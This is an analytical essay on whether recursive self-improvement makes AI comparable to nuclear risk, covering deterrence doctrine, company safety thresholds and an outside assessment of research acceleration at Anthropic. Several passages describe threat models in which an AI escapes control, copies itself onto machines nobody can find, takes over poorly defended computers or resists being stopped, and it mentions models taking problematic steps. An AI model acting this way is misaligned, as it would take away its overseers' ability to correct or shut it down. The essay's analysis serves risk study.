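The best-known comparison of AI with nuclear war is a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety released in May 2023 (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*). It calls for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent AI scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The sentence compares the risks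 as priorities, without mentioning self-improvement or explaining how AI would kill anyone. The press release's headline went further and put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War".

*Today's AI Threat*, an essay from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, objects that the sudden effects of a nuclear attack are a misleadingly simple model for AI, and suggests nuclear winter as a better one. It also warns that the nuclear comparison could revive the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the most dangerous moments of the arms race. Slow, diffuse harm does seem the better model for most of what AI does today, but RSI is the main reason to expect sudden effects.

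By 2026 the warnings were about self-improvement itself. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter, Barto et al., 2026) warned that AI could outpace society, escape human control or erode the checks on power. It said that a year's advances might take only weeks, but that scarce computing power, long training runs or diminishing returns might prevent this. Hinton was among its authors, as were OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, according to *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (Olson, 2026). Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reported that in the same month Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually, spoke of a "meaningful risk" of catastrophe "in the very near term" and said that most people could die. In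 November the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on such risks, published *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026).

Faster research doesn't hurt anyone by itself. Scribner (2026) makes this point about the RSI threshold in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* and says the danger comes from AI agents that people cannot control.

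**Loss of control** requires at least three further conditions. The improved AI must pursue something its developers didn't intend, people must fail to correct this in time, and the AI must be able to overcome people who resist it, probably using AI of their own. Speed most directly affects the chance of correction. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, expect human oversight to be minimal while AI systems design their successors. There is already some evidence of unintended behaviour. Olson reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Few are known to have caused harm outside the companies. These incidents make it more plausible that a more capable AI would do things nobody wanted, but they are weak evidence that it could keep people from stopping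 it. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that a very rapid takeoff could turn out well or badly depending on the AI's goals.

New weapons could cause a catastrophe even if people kept full control of their AI. Hendrycks and Khoja mention new kinds of drone, devastating cyberattacks, and missile defences strong enough to cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent. Most of these would need factories and test ranges that could keep up with the designs. A cyberattack needs much less, and a biological weapon falls somewhere between. ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), an Associated Press story, cites a 2025 report from the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute. The report found that AI could transform the design of pathogens, but in its scenario people still oversaw and carried out the attack. RAND also concluded that safeguards in nuclear command systems meant AI could not, at the time, cause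 the use of nuclear weapons. That could change if governments gave AI a part in the decision, or if AI broke into those systems.

Yudkowsky's 2013 scenario has far fewer obstacles. An AI emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, some within 72 hours, and uses the proteins to build molecular machinery. The scenario assumes that such machinery is possible and that an AI could design it with very little trial and error. Anyone who doubts either assumption will expect physical experiments to slow the process.

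To concentrate power, a small group would need a lead in AI that lasts long enough for it to entrench itself. It would also need AI that follows its orders and can do work for which leaders now depend on many people, some of whom might refuse. Better methods of controlling AI would therefore reduce the danger of AI escaping human control, but could increase the danger of concentrated power.

The risk of nuclear war does not depend on a comparable list of assumptions. The warheads exist, and some survivors of the two used in war are still alive. Even people who fear the worst from AI struggle to describe it. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over safety, wrote that it was "very difficult to convey specific scenarios". The comparison is fair about the size of the worst outcome, since extinction would be worse than most nuclear wars, but the evidence that AI could cause extinction is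 much more indirect.

### The fear of coming second

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) applies nuclear strategy to the race for superintelligence, which it defines as AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. (Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and Eric Schmidt used to run Google.) A country that builds such a system can threaten its rivals if it keeps control of the system, and endangers everyone if it loses control. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* concludes that rivals have a reason to stop the project in both cases.

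Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two critics of the argument, doubt that any country could gain a decisive lead, since American and Chinese AI are probably only months apart. Whether a few months matter depends on how progress compounds. Suppose two developers both have r = 2 and take 12 months to double their software efficiency for the first time, but one is six months behind the other. The leader completes its third doubling after about 26 months, when the follower is completing its second, so the leader's software is twice as efficient. About 13 months later, the leader completes its tenth doubling and the follower its fifth, so the leader's software is 32 times as efficient. At r = 1, a six-month lead would always make the leader's software about 1.4 times as efficient.

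The example leaves out everything that would help the follower, such as copying, stealing or waiting for the leader to hit a limit, and software efficiency isn't the same as military power. But it shows why RSI matters so much to strategists who would otherwise dismiss a six-month lead. Hendrycks and Khoja likewise cite "intelligence recursion", their term for fully autonomous AI research, in their reply to Wildeford and Delaney.

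Hendrycks and his co-authors think countries would respond by threatening sabotage. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine that neither side attacks because the other would destroy it in return. A country that saw a rival bidding for dominance could disrupt the project by cyberattack or, if that failed, by attacking its data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja consider such projects easy targets because the data centres are too large and give off too much heat to hide underground, security at most AI companies is lax, and the best chips come through fragile supply chains.

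Despite its similar name, MAIM relies on acting before a rival's project succeeds, whereas mutual assured destruction threatens retaliation after an attack. The country making the threat therefore has to know what its rival is doing early enough to act. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb secretly in Kazakhstan in 1949, but British and American weather aircraft fitted with paper filters collected radioactive particles from the air in the following days and weeks. Even so, some senior American officials did not believe, or did not want to believe, that their country's monopoly had ended until other intelligence confirmed it. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, the American military academy, argues that there is unlikely to be any equivalent of those filters for superintelligence.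 No country is likely to have intelligence-gathering good enough to tell when recursive improvement has properly begun, and people may take a long time to agree that superintelligence exists at all.

Detection was easier in 1949 than it would be under MAIM, because the aircraft only had to find traces of a bomb that had already exploded. A state planning sabotage would have to detect a rival's AI earlier, while the AI was still improving itself in a data centre that looked much the same from outside as one serving ordinary customers.

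Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most forecasts the process takes months to years, which leaves time to respond, and that spies can learn a good deal from companies with poor security. They also deny that deterrence needs an exact red line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, but they have not said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival seems eager to test the threshold. David Abecassis, another critic, suggests that the process might take only days or weeks, which would leave too little time to respond once its start was detected.

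Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argue that a country threatened with sabotage of its AI programme gains little by giving the programme up, because it would lose about as much either way. They also fear premature attacks based on poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race for superintelligence carries this danger, with or without MAIM, and that agreed steps of escalation would reduce it. They may be right about the race, but they also want countries to open their projects to one another and verify what they find, which suggests that deterrence based only on spying and threats would not be stable for long.

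The instability would exist even if an intelligence explosion were impossible, because a government that wrongly believed its rival was close to one would have the same reason to attack.

### Whether a mistake would be permanent

A self-improving AI could be harder to stop than a reactor. Fermi's team could end their experiment by putting the control rods back. Yudkowsky notes that uranium bricks will not try to push a rod out again, whereas an AI pursuing a goal may look for ways around an obstacle, perhaps by taking over poorly defended computers.

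At first, though, recursive self-improvement would be easier to stop than a bomb. As long as a developer controls the chips, it can end a training run, go back to an earlier set of weights or cut the power. None of these would work once the AI had copies on machines that nobody could find, or once a rival was ready to carry on. Switching the system off might also do too much harm if people depended on it for food or electricity. Permanence is therefore a result of losing control, not a separate danger, and how much warning people get depends on how quickly the AI improves. Chan, Winter and colleagues make this point when they warn that once an intelligence explosion begins, "the window for action may close".

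Before the first nuclear bomb test, some of the scientists considered whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Hendrycks and his co-authors recall that the physicist Arthur Compton set the limit for acceptable risk at about three chances in a million. Suppose an intelligence explosion has a 10% chance of happening and, if it happens, each of the three conditions for losing control has an even chance. Multiplying these gives a 1.25% chance of losing control, about 4,000 times Compton's limit.

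The weakness of the comparison is that those percentages are only an illustration. Physicists could calculate whether the atmosphere would burn, and the answer reassured them. No similar calculation exists for AI, so a sceptic can substitute much smaller percentages and nobody can show that they are wrong. But the example shows that a person can think catastrophe very unlikely and still find the risk unacceptable by Compton's standard.

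The Federation of American Scientists, which atomic scientists founded in 1945, asks in *Converging Risks* (2026) whether evidence for or against a danger would arrive while the outcome could still be changed. With nuclear weapons it did, but through the devastation of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. People learned more from later accidents, such as the Castle Bravo test, which showed weapon designers that lithium-7 could add to a bomb's yield. If people permanently lost control of AI, nobody could apply the lesson.

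### The case against the comparison

Critics of the nuclear comparison usually compare AI to another technology instead. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, likens it to electricity, as Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025) noted. Narayanan and Kapoor consider AI important but reject treating it like a separate species. Unlike a bomb, which has one purpose, AI has countless peaceful uses, and most of the people whom strict controls would affect intend no harm.

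Fission also has peaceful uses, and the Chicago experiment was itself a reactor. But the critics' argument is stronger on policy. Private companies build the leading AI systems, whereas governments kept their bomb scientists in isolation. AI's civilian value means that restrictions give up more benefits and are harder to enforce, though it doesn't make an uncontrolled system any safer.

Another objection is that AI will spread gradually. Electricity and the internet took years or decades to transform economies because firms had to reorganise around them, whereas Hiroshima showed the world in a single day what the atomic bomb could do. But RSI could happen inside one company that already uses its own models, long before hospitals or banks had adapted to them. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves limit the argument in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment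 Institute, 2026), where they point out that an attacker can do harm without slow organisational change. Gradual adoption therefore doesn't justify dismissing misuse, though it is a good reason to expect slow effects on employment.

The same essay makes the strongest case against treating AI like nuclear material. Countries could limit the spread of nuclear weapons, at enormous cost, because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI has no such physical bottleneck. Researchers everywhere know the main techniques, rival countries can match the best models within months, and anyone can download models that are only months behind. To keep dangerous abilities from spreading, a government would have to restrict more and more research and publication, and a single discovery that made training cheaper could still make those restrictions fail.

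Hendrycks and his co-authors compare advanced AI chips with uranium. The comparison holds for training the best models and running the experiments that RSI needs, because both take huge numbers of chips, which are scarce physical objects. It doesn't hold for using a finished model, which takes far fewer chips. A model's weights, unlike uranium, can also be copied, and the copy works as well as the original. Restricting chips could therefore limit a runaway research programme, but it can't do much about a dangerous model that is already in circulation.

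Kapoor and Narayanan add that a capability leads to disaster only through further steps, and that society can defend itself at each one. Someone planning a biological attack needs materials, equipment and practical skill that text cannot provide, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous substances. In computer security, automated tools have for years found flaws on a scale no person could match. These tools were freely available, and defenders used them well. The writer Derek Thompson, to whom the essay replies, worries that AI develops dangerous abilities its makers did not foresee, which makes it hard to know which defences to build. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that attackers got ahead for a time when the internet was new. If AI began improving much faster, defenders might face another such period before recovering from the last.

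Other sceptics think the comparison is premature because they don't expect an intelligence explosion. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, says in Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) that people have for years used each generation of models to help build the next, and that experiments in which AI trains new AI have brought minor improvements rather than creative leaps. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed preparing for a coordinated slowdown, loosely modelled on missile treaties. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa says the company's evidence shows that AI is helpful, but he sees no "great leap" in it. He also doubts that Anthropic really wants to slow down, and the computer scientist Mark Riedl complains of a "hype train".

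The suspicion about motives is reasonable. Anthropic had just filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, and a warning about a product's power can also serve as advertising. But that motive doesn't explain why Hinton, who has left Google, and Bengio, an academic, give similar warnings. Thickstun's point is more serious, because a loop that has run for years without exploding is evidence that people were still doing the decisive work. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, replies that this is changing, and that AI works much faster than the people it replaces. If the human share is shrinking, the past record can't settle the question.

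The strategic part of the comparison holds up best. Countries may fear a rival's lead, and act on that fear, even if nobody ever builds a superintelligence. The idea of a threshold is also mathematically sound, though nobody knows whether AI research can cross it. The claims about scale and permanence depend on further assumptions about control, and the critics are right that the case for fearing nuclear war depends on far fewer. The comparison is least reliable as a guide to prevention. Fermi could measure *k*, and American aircraft could detect a bomb test, but governments have no comparable way to tell how close an AI company is to a self-sustaining loop.

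## Company thresholds and the measured speed-up of AI research

Governments have no way to measure AI self-improvement, but the leading AI companies have promised to watch for it in their own labs. Their safety policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability or speeds of progress at which the developer says stronger safeguards must apply. The original idea was that a company would promise in advance that if a model showed a given ability, it would take specific steps before going any further.

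Semafor reported that Anthropic changed its policy in February 2026. Until then, the company had promised to stop training any model that reached a threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe. One executive explained the change by saying that such promises made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, contains two lists. The first covers what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do. For AI that can automate research, this means logging every critical step in the development of its models and having AI search the logs for problems. It also means testing the models for dangerous tendencies, running ambitious security projects, and publishing the findings with a review by at least one outside expert. The second list covers what Anthropic thinks every developer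 should do, and it is much harder to satisfy. A developer would need a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not steal the model or use it to cause a catastrophe. The argument would also have to cover insiders, including the chief executive, and the model itself.

Anthropic commits to delaying its models in only two situations. If it is clearly ahead of everyone else, it will wait until it can make those arguments. If all its competitors at that level can already make them, it will match their precautions. It says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases too. But if it crosses the threshold in a close race with careless competitors, it must monitor and disclose more but doesn't have to stop.

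Some of the safeguards are also unfinished. Anthropic announced in April that it had launched the security projects, but it is sceptical that isolated networks are feasible within one or two years, "when powerful AI may be developed".

### Testing for ability and testing for speed

Anthropic's models cross the threshold if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. They also cross it if AI progress accelerates dramatically, which means meeting three conditions. First, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the rate it would expect without much help from AI, and at twice the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Second, it must be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. Third, the trend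 must look likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

The doubling refers to results, so making every researcher twice as productive would not be enough. In the policy's example, computing and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, which multiplies "effective" computing by 9. Two years of this progress in one year would multiply it by 81.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also use both kinds of test. Their tests in the table come from the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. "SL3" and "SL4" are levels on RAND's five-level security scale. SL4 is meant to withstand most operations by the most capable state hackers.

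| Threshold | Test of ability | Test of speed | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, automated R&D | Could replace all its researchers at up to five times the cost | Twice the fastest earlier sustained rate, plausibly because of AI | Logging, testing, security projects, outside review |
| OpenAI, High | Helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would have in 2024 | None | "High" security controls |
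| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research scientist | A new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | None | AI has made progress substantially faster than in the past | Security at about SL3 |
| Google DeepMind, automation | Could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | None | Security at about SL4 |

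A company that doubled its pace would therefore meet Anthropic's threshold but fall far short of OpenAI's, which is fivefold. Google DeepMind gives no number, so it decides for itself what counts as substantial.

A developer can test a model's ability before using it, whereas a change in the speed of research takes months to detect. But a company that waited for full automation could miss a large acceleration before then. METR made this criticism in its May review of Anthropic's February risk report.

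A speed test also depends on what the company measures. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic was keeping a model more powerful than its best public one for internal use. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* put Model 2 only 1.5 points ahead on the company's index of general capability, or about a month of progress. Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of whether models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, while Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. An index that averages many abilities will barely show a gain limited to the few that drive recursive self-improvement.

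The measured speed-up also depends on what it is compared with. AI could contribute more and more to research while everything else slows down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic decided in July that this would not cross its threshold, even if progress were dramatically faster than it would be without AI, because the pace might simply continue. This is a defensible way to look for an explosion, but it means that AI could be doing most of a company's research without triggering the speed test. Anthropic concedes in the policy's change log that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

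### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Outsiders had little information until METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for just over eleven weeks from 12 August. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

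The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose from March 2024 to October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval covers only the statistical uncertainty in one analysis method. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR's overall judgment for well-specified tasks was "around twice", though it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, attributes that judgment to most of the METR staff who worked on the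 assessment, which suggests that not all of them shared it.

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause, though it thinks other factors influenced the first part of the acceleration, in late 2025. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

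Readers cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public, and METR says the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did so because the information could speed up other developers. The removed material included estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

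The reason for the redactions is plausible, since a list of what works at Anthropic would be valuable to any rival. But they affect some findings more than others. Outsiders can redraw the trend lines on the AECI graph, which METR published, but they can't test the 80% figure. The hidden evidence was also inconclusive to those who saw it. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were uncertain how to put it together.

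METR's independence also has limits. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) report for the Associated Press that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it free use of their models. One team member declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion. METR notes that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. These are reasons to want a second assessor, but they don't suggest that the estimate is too high. Anthropic had more to gain from a lower estimate, because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down during METR's assessment.

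### Other readings of the same graph

Including unreleased models makes it hard to argue that the graph shows a single jump at Mythos instead of a faster pace. Mythos, which Anthropic began using in early 2026, was a big step up from the Opus models before it. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that with public models alone, someone could argue that progress then returned to its earlier pace. Including the unreleased models also raised the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9.

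dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had an AI redraw METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, still fits the data quite well. If that is right, Anthropic did make about two years' progress in one, but part of the gain came from a single model, and progress should be slower the following year.

On another reading, the slope did get steeper, but for a different reason. Around the middle of 2024, AI companies learned to use reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards a model for correct results, to train models to reason at length before answering. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running series of comments begun in 2024, points out that the best scores on the public index then began to rise about twice as fast, with nearly all of the change coming from OpenAI. The pace of Anthropic's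 models didn't change in this way until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 were too weak, so perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from reasoning a year later.

Several observations support this explanation. If AI coding were now doubling the pace of research, OpenAI, which also uses it heavily, ought to have sped up a second time, but nostalgebraist sees only one acceleration at each company. The explanation would also help explain why the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes everyone, since OpenAI's faster pace would already be part of the baseline. METR's confidence about training compute doesn't rule it out, because a better method can raise scores without faster growth in compute. METR's judgment that AI took over during the year from whatever started the acceleration counts against it, but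 that judgment rests on redacted evidence. Public data could eventually help settle the question, because a one-off improvement in method should leave a straight line, while research that AI keeps speeding up should bend the line further upwards. A single year is too short to tell the two apart.

### Whether Anthropic has crossed its line

Anthropic's view has shifted within a year. Its February risk report put the risk of catastrophe from automated research at "very low". In its May review, METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. The argument relied heavily on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the report if the report had been its only source of information.

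Anthropic's August report covered models in use on 15 July. SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic said it had not reached the doubling, but that "we are less confident in this assessment" than before. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, METR found that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just under two. Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version, and reasonably suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

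In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the main assessment, METR agrees that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe but considers it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". In the same week, Anthropic told prospective investors in its stock-market launch filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed it.

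Cotra has a good case under the policy's wording. Anthropic need only "observe or expect" a doubling, and a measurement of 1.9 is as close to 2 as could be expected. AI's part in the doubling need only be plausible and substantial, and METR's 80% is well above that. The policy also requires that progress be likely to accelerate further, which the absence of visible bottlenecks supports.

The weak point is the baseline. To reach the threshold, Anthropic has to double the fastest sustained rate it has observed without much help from AI, but the policy doesn't say whether this means its own fastest rate or anyone's. If OpenAI's pace after 2024 counts, Anthropic may be well short of twice that. METR also notes that its estimate could be too high if the historical rate was unusually slow. The policy's text therefore supports Cotra's reading but doesn't require it, and Anthropic decides which reading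 to apply.

Companies can revise the thresholds they set for themselves, and Anthropic has revised this one twice since February, in April and July. It described the first revision as mostly a clarification. Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, any leading laboratory will change the threshold or find some other way to ignore the event. He would rather see companies honour a threshold even when they think the case "should not count", because otherwise a promise made in advance is worth little. Anthropic's threshold matters in practice because once the company concludes that a model has crossed it, the company must submit any heavily redacted risk report on that model to a full outside review.

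### From doubled progress to tenfold researchers

Cotra gets from doubled progress to researchers who work about ten times as fast in three steps.

The first separates software from hardware. A model's capability depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its software. Suppose each normally contributes one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. If progress doubles to four units and compute still contributes one, software must contribute three, which means improving three times as fast as before. Cotra arrives at a factor of 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because both the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

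Next comes the division between people and experiments. If researchers' labour becomes *L* times as fast while the computing available for experiments stays on its old trend, software improves

L^w

times as fast, where *w* is the weight of labour in research. Cotra treats labour and experiments as equally important, so *w* is 0.5, and labour must speed up by the square of the improvement in software. That gives 4 to 9.

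The table starts from the top of that range and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Speed-up of software | Speed-up of labour |
|---|---|---|
| Progress doubled, all because of AI; software had supplied half of it; *w* = 0.5 | 3 | 9 |
| AI caused only 80% of the acceleration | 2.6 | 6.8 |
| Software had supplied two-thirds of progress | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| Progress is only 1.4 times as fast | 1.8 | 3.2 |
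| *w* = 0.7 | 3 | 4.8 |
| *w* = 0.3 | 3 | 39 |

The weight of labour affects the result most because it enters as an exponent and magnifies errors in the other inputs. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of how well researchers can replace experiments would allow a weight close to 1, which gives a result of 3, or a weight close to 0, at which no speed-up of labour would be enough. The measured acceleration matters almost as much. METR's outer values of 1.3 and 3 give 2.6 and 25. The two uncertainties are connected because if scarce chips made extra research labour nearly worthless, AI could not have produced the acceleration METR attributes to it by speeding up researchers. The 80% figure, if accepted, is therefore some evidence that chips constrain research less than the more pessimistic estimate implies.

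As ideas get harder to find, AI's help has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. In the last step, Cotra accounts for this by raising the estimate to about tenfold, and calls it very uncertain.

The correction could be much bigger. If software efficiency normally triples in a year but has improved three times as fast for six months, it is now three times as high as it would otherwise have been. With returns to research of r = 1, each further gain takes three times as much research, which at equal weights means nine times as much labour. Multiplied by the original nine, that gives 81. Nobody at Anthropic reports anything like that. If software has improved only twice as fast, the same arithmetic gives 12, which happens to match the twelvefold speed-up that some Anthropic staff informally report. Tenfold therefore fits best with the lower end of Cotra's range for software, or with an acceleration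 that AI began to drive only recently.

Cotra means a literal tenfold speed-up, as if each researcher could do ten days of thinking, reading, talking and typing in one day. This would help far more than giving each researcher nine extra colleagues, who would have to be briefed and coordinated.

### What more code is worth

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote 80% of its merged code, up from a few per cent before the company released its coding agent in February 2025. It also reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. That daily amount had previously been flat for four years.

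The company itself says the eightfold figure "is almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code without regard to their quality. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, estimated what the gain might be. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else, eight times the code makes them √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. This estimate hardly changes when Kwa varies how well code can substitute for the rest of the job, but it falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code.

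AI may also use more lines of code to do the same thing. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers allowed to use AI wrote roughly 1.8 times as much code per task, though with a very wide margin of error. Correcting for this reduces the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold, which implies that researchers are only about twice as productive. Some of the new code does things nobody would have bothered with before, such as drawing an elaborate chart of a project's tasks. Kwa's central guess is 2.5.

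That was in July, and it is far from ten. Some of the gap reflects real change, since the volume of code was growing fast and AI probably helps with more than code. The rest arises because the two figures measure different things. Kwa uses weights suggested by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in which labour counts for 0.55. On those weights, research goes twice as fast when researchers are 3.5 times as productive. But by Cotra's first step, research output has to triple to double overall progress while compute grows at its old rate, and that requires researchers to be 7.4 times as productive. The 7.4 figure is the relevant one under the wording of Anthropic's policy.

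Surveys give figures in between, but they are the weakest evidence. In March, the median estimate among 130 members of Anthropic's research teams was that the Mythos Preview model had raised their output about fourfold. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* points out that, taken at face value, the claim means Anthropic would be indifferent between having its AI and having no AI but a technical staff that worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings. The post considers this very unlikely. Answers also depend heavily on the question. In a broader survey by METR, respondents said that AI made them about three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. The developers in METR's 2025 trial got even the direction wrong, believing that AI had made them about 20%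 faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

All these estimates predate METR's assessment, and most forecasts turned out too low. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected progress to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

Anthropic sketches three futures. In the first, the trend stalls, perhaps because good research judgment does not come from more training, or because chips and electricity run short. The company considers this unlikely because no ability it measures has yet stopped improving. In the second, AI does most of the development while people choose the directions and judge the results, and a firm of 100 people can do the work of 10,000 or more. The third is full RSI. Judging by METR's findings, Anthropic is somewhere on the way into the second. In May, by the company's count, Claude succeeded in 76% of its most open-ended coding tasks, up 50 percentage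 points in six months, with another copy of Claude judging what counted as success.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's best-known figure, the hundredfold rise in the share of research computing that goes to AI coding, measures an input. A company could use a hundred times as much AI and get only a small improvement, especially if it had used very little before. OpenAI's RSI Index is closer to a test of ability. Neither measures how much faster OpenAI's models are improving, so nobody can compare the company's progress with the fivefold speed in its own framework.

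In October 2026, Google DeepMind found no significant acceleration, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

Yet AI was writing most of Google DeepMind's production code, as it was at Anthropic. If both reports are right, the share of code that AI writes is a very poor measure of how fast a company is progressing. The share of code changes that people still had to steer or contribute to, about 88%, may be more informative. The two companies also measure themselves with different indices, and no outside group has done at Google DeepMind what METR did at Anthropic.

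Even when the index is steady, AI may be supplying the extra research effort needed to maintain that pace. Anthropic excluded this case from its threshold in July. The same possibility could reconcile the October report with an interview published on 29 November. According to The News International, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains in that interview. Alternatively, the pace may have changed since the report, or Kavukcuoglu may have been using the phrase loosely for AI that helps engineers.

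## Why a system is a poor judge of its own improvement

The math of compounding assumes that every change a system accepts is a real gain. If the system accepts changes based on a faulty check, it compounds mistakes instead. AI systems already do some of this checking. When Anthropic measured how often Claude succeeded at open-ended coding tasks, another copy of Claude judged which attempts had succeeded.

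### What counts as an improvement

A change is an improvement only relative to some criterion. Shorter answers, for example, are better for a reader in a hurry but worse for one who needs the details. Chen and colleagues, who surveyed 1,250 papers on self-improvement in July 2026, define a system as improving itself when it helps produce a version that some evaluator ranks higher. "Verifier" here means whatever makes that judgment, whether a test suite, a proof checker, a model or a person.

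Anyone who hears that a system has improved should ask whether its score rose, whether the ability the score is meant to measure also rose, and whether anything else got worse.

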